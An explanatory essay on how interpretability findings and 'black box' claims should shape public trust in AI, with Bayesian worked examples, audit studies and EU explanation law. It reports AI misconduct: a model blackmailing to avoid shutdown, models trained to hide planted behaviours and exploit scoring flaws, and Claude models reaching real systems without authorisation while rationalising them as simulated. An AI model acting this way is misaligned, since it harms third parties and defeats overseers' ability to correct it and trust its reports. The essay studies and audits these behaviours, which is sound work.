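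The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Suppose people normally follow 45% of wrong recommendations and reading the article raises this to 50%. If each person saw only one wrong recommendation, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. An increase to 55% would require about 390. Showing each person several recommendations would reduce these numbers, but the effect might be smaller than in either example, because people usually read the news days or weeks before deciding whether to follow a model's advice.

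## Does calling models black boxes distort trust as well?

Readers also hear the opposite of the optimistic story, that AI models are black boxes that nobody understands. This claim, too, can be stronger or weaker than the evidence warrants. People may reject good advice if they take it to mean that nobody can tell whether a model works, or accept bad advice if they take it to mean that the model has mysterious powers.

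### The case for saying that nobody understands

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes him and adds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have admitted much the same. Amodei wrote in his essay that outsiders who find this alarming are "right to be concerned". The business school Chicago Booth repeats that passage in an article on interpretable AI.

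Yudkowsky and Soares think the public should know this because people reasonably assume that engineers understand what they build. That was true of the chess program Deep Blue, whose engineers would not have put in a part without knowing what it did. But nobody put in the parts of a language model, so even its developers can be surprised by what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way it needs to go to deal with the big problems in AI. They doubt it can catch up at the current pace, since each generation of models is much more complex than the last.

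An obvious objection to the term "black box" is that engineers can inspect every number in a model, but a complete printout of activations would explain the model at the wrong level. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics governs the differential, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears.

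The claim that "nobody understands" large models is well supported if it means that nobody has a complete account of how one works. Jacob Hilton makes this kind of claim when he estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models. The claim is false if it means that researchers can't explain anything a model does, because they have shown that an internal state representing Texas affects Claude's answer about Dallas. Readers who see only the short version have to guess which meaning is intended. Some bluntness is understandable in a reply to investors who had told two governments that the problem was "resolved".

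### Salvaggio's objection

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) agrees with Amodei that nobody can follow the calculations inside a large model. But he objects that people now also use the phrase "black box" for things that companies know perfectly well.

Salvaggio starts with a test in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 84% of its responses, and news outlets such as Axios linked the result to the mysterious inner workings of AI. Salvaggio points out that the testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown. In another test, Claude reported fraud in an imaginary drug trial after Anthropic's researchers told it to "act boldly" in service of its values. He thinks these instructions explain the behaviour better than any hidden moral reasoning.

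Salvaggio therefore separates interpretability from transparency. Transparency means publishing the training data, the criteria for choosing it, the rules for altering what users type, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a company gives its model. He traces much of the distinctive character of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to one line in its system prompt that told it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls keeping this sort of information secret "shallow opacity", because the party in power could explain the decision if it wanted to.

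If a bank tells a rejected applicant that its model is a black box, that may be true of the calculation, but people at the bank are still responsible for choosing the data and deciding what score was too low. According to Salvaggio, earlier campaigners against black boxes wanted to know about such choices, not about the mathematics of neural networks.

He does overstate how much is known. He writes that whatever is most common in the training data is most common in the output, but that doesn't explain how Claude adds 36 and 59. The blackmail prompt doesn't fully explain the blackmail either, since Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone in a similar test. But Anthropic's audit of that later model supports his main point, because researchers had to search the training data to confirm why it sometimes answered in Russian. An outsider who could read the model's activations but not the data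 could only have suspected the reason.

Salvaggio also argues that mystery helps to sell AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, for tasks from recommending music to recommending medical treatment, although 64% to 74% of people in four polls expected the opposite. They attribute this to people with less knowledge finding AI magical and feeling awe. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were the more willing ones. Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. The causal explanation is tentative because they measured people's knowledge rather than changing it. Still, a message that makes AI sound unfathomable could attract the people least able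 to judge it.

### Doctors and judges are hard to explain too

Other people are put off when they don't understand how a model works. Many professionals interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) were concerned about opaque mechanisms. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) asked whether part of this reluctance comes from a mistaken comparison with human doctors. They ran five experiments with 2,699 people and a sixth with online advertisements.

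In the first, participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. As in the zipper experiments, they rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7 before and after trying to explain it. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) concludes that people were more aware of their limited understanding of algorithms. Even after writing an explanation, however, participants rated their understanding 0.69 points higher for the doctor, so the original gap had shrunk by only a little over a third.

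Cadario and colleagues then showed some participants a simple diagram of how doctors or algorithms judge photographs of moles. In one experiment, this cut the gap between people's willingness to use doctors and algorithms from 0.57 points to 0.01, and in another from 1.08 to 0.58. They also tested two advertisements for a real skin cancer app. People clicked 3.3% of the time on the one that described the app as checking whether moles are cancerous, and about 6.4% of the time on the one that described it as checking how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour.

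Few people would say those extra words explain what happens inside a model. One of the diagrams used features that doctors learn to look for, such as an uneven border, but a neural network trained on photographs may use different ones. The experiments are good evidence that feeling unable to see how an app works makes people reluctant to use it, and that a small amount of plausible information can change this. They can't show whether that reluctance was justified, because that depends on the app's accuracy, which neither advertisement mentioned.

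Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same illusion in other decisions. Their participants felt they understood judges, radiologists and recruiters better than algorithms doing the same jobs. The researchers suspected that people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that a human expert does something similar. To test this, they told some of 400 participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a prisoner will reoffend, and others that they are very bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64 out of 7, and the second at 3.76. Ratings for an algorithm hardly differed (3.96 and 3.99). After participants tried to explain the process, all the averages were between 3.1 and 3.3.

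In another experiment, which measured trust, 300 participants imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them after a video interview. Some first had to write about how they differed from a recruiter.

| Who made the decision | Felt understanding (1–7) | Trust in the decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| Recruiter, after participants wrote about the differences | 4.58 | 3.63 |
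| Algorithm | 4.09 | 2.88 |

Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The gap in understanding between recruiter and algorithm was 1.52 points and the spread was about 1.7, so *d* was 0.90, which is large. For trust, *d* was 0.82.

A mediation analysis linked about 37% of the gap in trust (0.44 of 1.18 points) to felt understanding, so most of the distrust had some other source. Young (2022) suggests one in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*. Becoming a judge takes years of competition, and people may reasonably treat that career as evidence of sound decisions without knowing how the judge reaches them. She thinks a good record would reassure people about an algorithm in the same way.

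Bonezzi and colleagues also found that people demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans. The difference was largest for hiring (*d* = 0.73) and smallest for medical scans (*d* = 0.36). They argue that this double standard could harm society if it keeps out algorithms that are more accurate than the humans they would replace. As Young notes, someone has to show that the algorithms are more accurate. A stricter standard may also be justified because one flawed algorithm can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases.

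### What later studies add

Comparing AI with humans can change how people judge either one. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, who rated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. People who had first considered AI systems worried more about human recruiters, and people who had first considered human recruiters worried less about AI, although they had learned nothing new about it.

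*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak), a later paper that shares two authors with *The Human Black-Box*, reports that merely believing an explanation is available, without reading it, can make people feel they understand an algorithm and lead them to rely on it without good reason. News that scientists can see inside a model might reassure people for the same reason, and calling models black boxes might usefully remove that reassurance. On the other hand, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions may do more to overcome their reluctance to use it than showing them how it works.

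Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent test of a warning in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using language models for health information. Some of the second group also saw cards explaining why these risks arise, for example because models generate text from probabilities. The risk cards lowered average trust to 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the disclaimer (*d* = −0.45). The risk cards did not make people more confident about when to use a model (3.85, against 3.97 with the disclaimer), and adding the explanations had no significant effect on either measure.

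The lower trust may have been an improvement, since people who knew less about AI started with more trust and lost more of it. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their cards also described specific risks with examples. The claim that nobody understands these systems gives people even less help in deciding which answers to doubt, and its effect on reliance hasn't been tested.

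Calling a model a black box might not make people cautious. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how an unexplained diagnosis could be more persuasive than an explained one. A doctor who disagrees with an AI and can't see its reasons may think it noticed something she missed. If she can see that it noticed the same things she did but interpreted them differently, she has less reason to change her mind.

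*Sensemaking and AI* (di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) provides experimental evidence of a related problem. When people's own approach to a task unexpectedly failed, they became more likely to blindly accept an unexplained AI suggestion. Some became so absorbed in working out why the AI might be right that they neglected the original task.

### Three things that "understood" can mean

Salvaggio, Young and Gao are mostly talking about different things when they seem to disagree about whether anyone understands AI. Salvaggio is writing about how a model was built, including its data and instructions, Young about how well it performs in tests, and Gao about how it computes its answers.

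*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites Anders Søgaard's distinction between not knowing how training data produced a model's internal numbers and not knowing why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. Knowing one does not guarantee knowing the other, and a company could publish everything about how it built a model without answering either question.

People can be right to trust a model without knowing how it computes its answers. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Chicago Booth notes that there is no easy way to examine what it learned about proteins, but biologists can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured in a laboratory. Tests like these can support quite precise claims. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, chosen at random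 from the kind it will face in use, then with 95% confidence its error rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 1,000 cases that is about 0.3%, whatever happens inside the model.

The calculation fails if real cases differ from the test cases, or if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers found signs of the second problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When either happens, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use, so the warning that nobody fully understands the model is a good reason for caution.

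People can also be right to distrust a model that researchers have partly traced. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to a cosine problem found that it had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, which was a reason to distrust it. Transluce's demonstration with 9.11 and 9.9 explained one error without showing that the model was reliable on other sums. Yudkowsky praised it, but observed that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line computer program. Even complete knowledge of a model can give people reason to reject it, since anyone who knew the bar exam model's one rule would refuse to use it despite its high accuracy.

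People often weigh accuracy against interpretability sensibly when someone sets out the choice. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people, which found that people want AI they can interpret but put accuracy first. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose between more accurate and more transparent systems. Accuracy was more popular in medicine than in hiring, finance or law.

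*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports a similar pattern from two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, which considered the question over five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explanations at least as much. One reason they gave was that explanations help people learn and improve their prospects, which is more useful to a rejected job applicant than to a patient who needs the right diagnosis.

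## How much should an explanation raise trust in a decision?

An explanation can be evidence about a model's accuracy, though the citizens' juries weighed the two against each other as if people had to choose between them. If a model gives better reasons when it is right than when it is wrong, a good reason should make people more confident in its answer, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much more.

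### Updating on an explanation

Odds are another way to write a probability, so that odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is a multiplication:

odds that the decision is right, given the explanation = odds beforehand × P(explanation | right) / P(explanation | wrong)

How much an explanation should raise our trust in a decision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often right decisions come with an explanation this convincing, divided by how often wrong decisions do. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the explanation should not change our trust, however good it looks.

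ChatGPT-4o was right in 73.4% of the cases that Khanna and colleagues gave to medical students, so the odds that a diagnosis was right were 0.734/0.266, or 2.76. Suppose, using invented figures, that a convincing explanation accompanies 90% of its right diagnoses and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises them to 3.10 and the probability to 75.6%. A student who finds the explanation convincing should therefore be about two percentage points more confident in the diagnosis.

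In the experiment, when wrong advice came with an explanation, students who had started with the right diagnosis moved a further 15.2 points away from it. That shift doesn't measure how accurate they thought the model was, but it gives a rough sense of scale. To justify treating the model as 15.2 points more accurate, at 88.6%, a right diagnosis would have to be about 2.8 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a convincing explanation. If 90% of right diagnoses came with one, no more than about 32% of wrong ones could.

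Kim and colleagues' factual questions allow a rough estimate, from real data, of how much a consistent explanation should raise trust. Nine of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction. If explanations for right answers never contradicted themselves, a consistent explanation was 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. Half the answers were wrong, so a reader who looked for contradictions and found none should have moved from 50% to about 57% confidence that the answer was right. Twelve explanations is a very small sample, but it suggests that consistency alone justifies only a small rise in trust.

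An unconvincing explanation can be more informative than a convincing one. In the invented case, 10% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones lack a convincing explanation, so the ratio is 0.5 and confidence should fall from 73.4% to 58.0%. Confidence should rise slightly after most explanations and fall sharply after a few, so that it still averages 73.4%. Someone who becomes more confident after every explanation must therefore be making a mistake.

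The starting probability should also reflect what the person already knows about the case. A student whose diagnosis differs from the model's has reason to start below 73.4%.

Physicians seem to have overestimated the value of citations as evidence in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). With a model's help, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were first wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When they were first right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer 8% of the time without a citation and 65% of the time with one. Right answers may well have had citations more often, which would justify some extra confidence, and the answers with citations may also have differed in other ways. Even so, physicians who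 saw a citation followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

### Warranted trust

The calculation needs two frequencies that people rarely know. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a test that does not need them. It treats trust as a belief that a model will keep a "contract", meaning a stated behaviour such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. Trust is warranted if it results from the model's actual ability to keep the contract. To check this, researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse at keeping the contract, and measure trust again. If trust stays the same, it was unwarranted.

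Jacovi and colleagues describe a person who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface, and they call this trust unwarranted even if the model is accurate. An attractive interface often comes with an accurate model, because companies with large budgets tend to build both. But the person would trust the model just as much if its predictions became worse.

If attractive interfaces are more common on accurate models, then by Bayes' rule an attractive interface is weak evidence of accuracy, and a small rise in trust is reasonable. But this association can disappear once companies learn that attractive interfaces increase sales. Fluent explanations have the same weakness, since a developer can train a model to write more convincingly without making it more accurate.

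Warranted trust can come from how a model reasons or from how it performs. To trust its reasoning, a person must understand the process the model actually uses and see that it matches their idea of good reasoning. A patient who doesn't know how doctors diagnose preeclampsia can't make that comparison, so even a perfect circuit diagram of the model could not give her this kind of trust. She could still rely on the model's test results. She could also rely on a specialist who had studied the diagram, but whether that trust was warranted would depend on the specialist's competence and honesty.

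### What findings about internals can support

A finding about how a model reached a decision should raise trust in that decision only if the finding would probably have been different had the decision been wrong. Many findings don't meet this condition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about visual disturbances, researchers found that it had represented preeclampsia, but a model that wrongly suspected preeclampsia would represent it too. A doctor can use the finding to see what the model suspected and compare that with the patient's symptoms, but the finding alone is weak evidence that the suspicion was correct.

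Signs of a bad process can be much stronger evidence. In the cosine example, the model had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. Suppose researchers could detect this in 12% of a model's wrong answers and 1% of its right ones. Finding it would divide the odds that an answer is right by 12, lowering confidence from 73.4% to about 19%. Not finding it would multiply the odds by 0.99/0.88, or 1.125 again, raising confidence only to 75.6%. Such a tool would be valuable for catching errors, but the answers it passed would deserve little extra trust.

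Trusting a model with a whole task requires evidence from many cases. Ordinary testing provides most of it, but knowing how the model works can help identify where it is likely to fail. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit model that is right only half the time. If an explanation showed that it was right for 80% of people with long credit histories and 20% of people with short ones, a loan officer could follow it for the first group and ignore it for the second, even though the model's overall accuracy had not changed.

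A user who relies on a developer's assurance is trusting a company's account of its own model. A developer might report that it searched a model's internals and found no hidden aims. Users would need to know whether the company is honest, especially since it sells the model. They would also need to know how often the search finds a hidden aim when there is one.

### Searches that find nothing

If *p* is the probability of a fault before the search and *d* is the chance that the search detects an existing fault, then after a search that finds nothing,

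P(fault | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

This assumes that the search never reports a fault in a sound model. To estimate *d*, researchers plant faults in models and ask auditors who have not been told what the faults are to find them.

Anthropic tested whether AI auditors could find the hidden motive of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring program. Without access to the training data, auditors using natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Auditors without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The company calls the exercise a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

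Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an audit as a success only if the auditor established that the model had learned about the flaws it was exploiting. Noticing that it put chocolate in recipes was not enough. The 15% is therefore the chance of finding the cause, and the chance of noticing odd behavior may be much higher. The autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

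Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*, that covered more kinds of fault. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was correct.

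The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time when limited to chatting with the model. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, and did not look inside the suspect model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

The table shows how much each search should reassure someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden fault. The 10% is invented, and the calculation assumes the measured rates apply to that fault.

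| Search that finds nothing | Detection rate | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auditors without natural language autoencoders | 3% (upper limit) | 9.7% |
| Anthropic's auditors with them | 15% (upper estimate) | 8.6% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |

The two exercises had different faults, auditors and rules for success, so the table does not show that chatting works better than natural language autoencoders.

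An average can hide large differences even within one exercise. The chat-only investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in one group of models that had learned them from descriptive documents. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

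The detection rate also depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator. It used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Tools that read or changed the models' internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. One of these tools, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%. A stronger investigator might do better with all of these tools.

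Repeating a search helps only if the attempts can fail for different reasons. If each attempt has a 15% chance of finding a fault, ten independent attempts would find it about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). But if the fault leaves no trace in the layer the tool reads, all ten attempts will miss it.

False alarms also weaken a clean result. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the exercise can't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound one, and the rules required ten guesses anyway. If the best search also raised an alarm for 30% of sound models, the chance of a fault after a clean result would rise from 4.5% to 6.3%. A developer could measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by giving the team that does its real audits a mix of altered and unaltered copies of its own model.

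### Legal rights to an explanation

People affected by a decision often want an explanation so that they can challenge it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information was untrue, because the actual assessment had led the phone company to reject her.

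The EU court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person affected by an automated decision to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" excludes a plausible account of some other calculation. The explanation must also be concise and clear enough for the person to contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, but an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result might. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

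This right covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a person makes a decision based on a system's output. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law does not already provide the same right.

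The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the court's standard should apply to that article too, since both rights exist to help people challenge decisions. That seems reasonable, but the GDPR refers to the "logic involved" in a decision, while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the decision's main elements. BEUC wants official guidelines to settle how companies should interpret Article 86.

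#### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by a privacy think tank, confirms that the general date did not change. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so on a plain reading it already applies.

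In practice this is less certain, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, and a company might argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The duty to tell people about the use of a high-risk system is also in the postponed part, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as having a grace period. Someone could therefore have a right to an explanation before anyone has to tell them that a high-risk system was used. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates.

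#### Comparing the law with features and circuits

| What the person may ask | What a feature or circuit finding could add | What usually answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Which of my data did the system use, and how? | Evidence that a state linked to some of the data affected the output | A record of the inputs and tests that change them |
| Would different data have changed the result? | Little | Running the model again with different data |
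| What role did the system play? | Nothing | An account of who decided and how they used the output |
| What were the main elements of the decision? | Part of the model's calculation | The important inputs, the score and the cut-off |

Most of these answers do not require anyone to look inside the model. If a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns €2,400 a month but accepts the same application with €2,700, the bank can tell her so in one sentence, whatever mechanism produced the result. A list of the 286,000 neurons that a large model needs for one token would be closer to the detailed description that the court considered unsuitable.

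Findings about a model's internals could add more when the model infers something that is not on the form. Suppose a bank does not ask about ethnicity, but its model infers it from names and postcodes. Changing only the postcode might have little effect, because the name still gives the model much the same information. Researchers could look for an internal state that represents ethnicity, suppress it and see whether the model's decisions on many applications change. A regulator could use the result as evidence of discrimination, and it has the power to demand access and hire experts to check the work. The applicant would need only the conclusion and a way to contest the decision.

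A short list of the facts the bank used may be better evidence about the applicant's own case than any account of the model, because she can check it. Suppose mistakes in people's files cause half of all wrong rejections and no right ones, and that applicants always notice them. If she finds a mistake, she has grounds for a challenge. Finding none is twice as likely if the rejection was right as if it was wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2), so someone who was 73.4% confident in the decision should now be about 85% confident.

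## What would a calibrated public claim say?

A calibrated claim is as strong as the evidence warrants. Readers can judge whether a claim is calibrated, and how much an explanation should raise their trust, only if whoever makes the claim says how often the method fails and what a failure looks like. News readers rarely get this information, even when researchers have published it, as they did with the one-in-four estimate for circuit tracing.

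| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The model and the behaviour studied | A mechanism found in one model may work differently in another |
| The kind of claim: presence, causal, general or complete | A model can hold information that never affects its answer |
| The share of cases in which the method worked | Published examples are usually the successes |
| The intervention that tested the claim | Without one, the finding may be only a correlation |
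| The comparison with a simpler method or a random network | Either can sometimes do as well |
| What the account leaves out | The missing part may have decided the outcome |
| What a reader may now do differently | A true finding may give no reason to rely on the model more |

A company that credits a complicated tool for a result should also report what happened when it tried a simpler one. This comparison is easy to overlook because an impressive result seems not to need it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the Claude Sonnet tests, where a simple change to the activations worked better than complex methods.

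Researchers sometimes also say how finished their work is, and journalists should pass this on. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of short notes, Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

Pessimistic claims need the same details. A calibrated version of "Nobody understands how AI works" would be "Nobody can give a complete account of how a large language model produces its answers, but researchers have found internal states that affect some of them."

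### Rewriting a headline

A typical headline about the circuit-tracing work of March 2025 might read "Scientists can now see how AI thinks". This implies a complete account of every model. A more accurate headline would be "Researchers trace some of the steps behind a chatbot's answers", and the story could begin like this:

> Researchers at Anthropic have traced some of the internal steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller AI models, uses to answer certain questions. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern linked to Texas became active inside the model, which answered "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the pattern affects the answer, although the model also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers say the method gave them satisfying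 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of the computation. Users cannot tell from this work which of the model's answers to trust. Anthropic, which did the research, also sells the model.

The paragraph makes a causal claim about one prompt and describes the experiment behind it. It states the claim without "may" or "could" because the researchers changed the internal state and saw the answer change. How far the result extends is uncertain, so the qualifications are about other prompts and the rest of the computation.

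A reporter with room for another sentence could address the missing comparison by asking whether a simpler method, such as the logit lens, would also have found Texas. Another useful check is to try the original method where researchers already know the answer, as Goodfire set out to do in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

### Anthropic's account of why its models misbehaved

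The standard is harder to apply when a developer explains its model's motives. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that Claude "believed" the systems it found were part of a simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the explanation about Claude's beliefs, saying the company had been wrong to describe them so confidently when its only evidence was the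 model's own statements.

The sentence "The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation" was true in July and would still have been true in September. Using "believed" instead turned a description of the text into a claim about the model's internal state, which the company had not yet investigated.

#### The models and the behaviour

The September assessment does well on the first line of the standard. It covers Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model. It attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and "recklessness", where it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

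Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But the four incidents include only seven runs, and the company studied only three of the incidents in depth. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most worrying incident.

#### What kind of claim about motive?

For Mythos 5, the main claim is that bias led the model to conclude it was in a simulation. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

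Some of that gap may be reasonable. Anthropic had told the model earlier that it had no internet access, and a model should give its instructions some weight. The copies did not see that earlier context. The change over time is harder to defend. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Fewer than 200 actions later, this had fallen to about 15%, even though there were more signs by then that the environment was real. The instruction about internet access was there throughout, so it cannot explain the fall.

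The model's answers also depended on who the researchers said would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked an ordinary question and 27% of the time when they described its answer as a private note. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

This supports the conclusion that the stated belief was poorly justified. It doesn't show that the model was lying, and Anthropic reports no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

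#### The interventions

The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. At one decision, adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of continuations that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went outside the test stayed at about 45%. The model's stated view of its surroundings therefore seems to have had little influence on what it did at that point.

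Some evidence did change Mythos 5's behaviour. When the transcript included an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet, it never continued with the original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to use stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before the decision, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", a tendency to continue what the model has already started, which would explain much of the behaviour without any hidden aim.

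The same experiments suggest a different explanation for Opus 4.7, which had recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company but had apparently assumed that it had permission. When continuing from its unedited transcript, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding proof that the company was an established business made almost no difference (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A headline that gave "Claude" a single motive would therefore be wrong about at least one model.

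#### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for unexpressed doubts in Mythos 5. The model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations indicated that something was real. A second tool, the template lens, scores how much an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It detected signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

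These are presence claims. The interventions changed what the model read, not its activations, so they do not show that a hidden doubt affected its behaviour. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, for instance "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may only have described the text.

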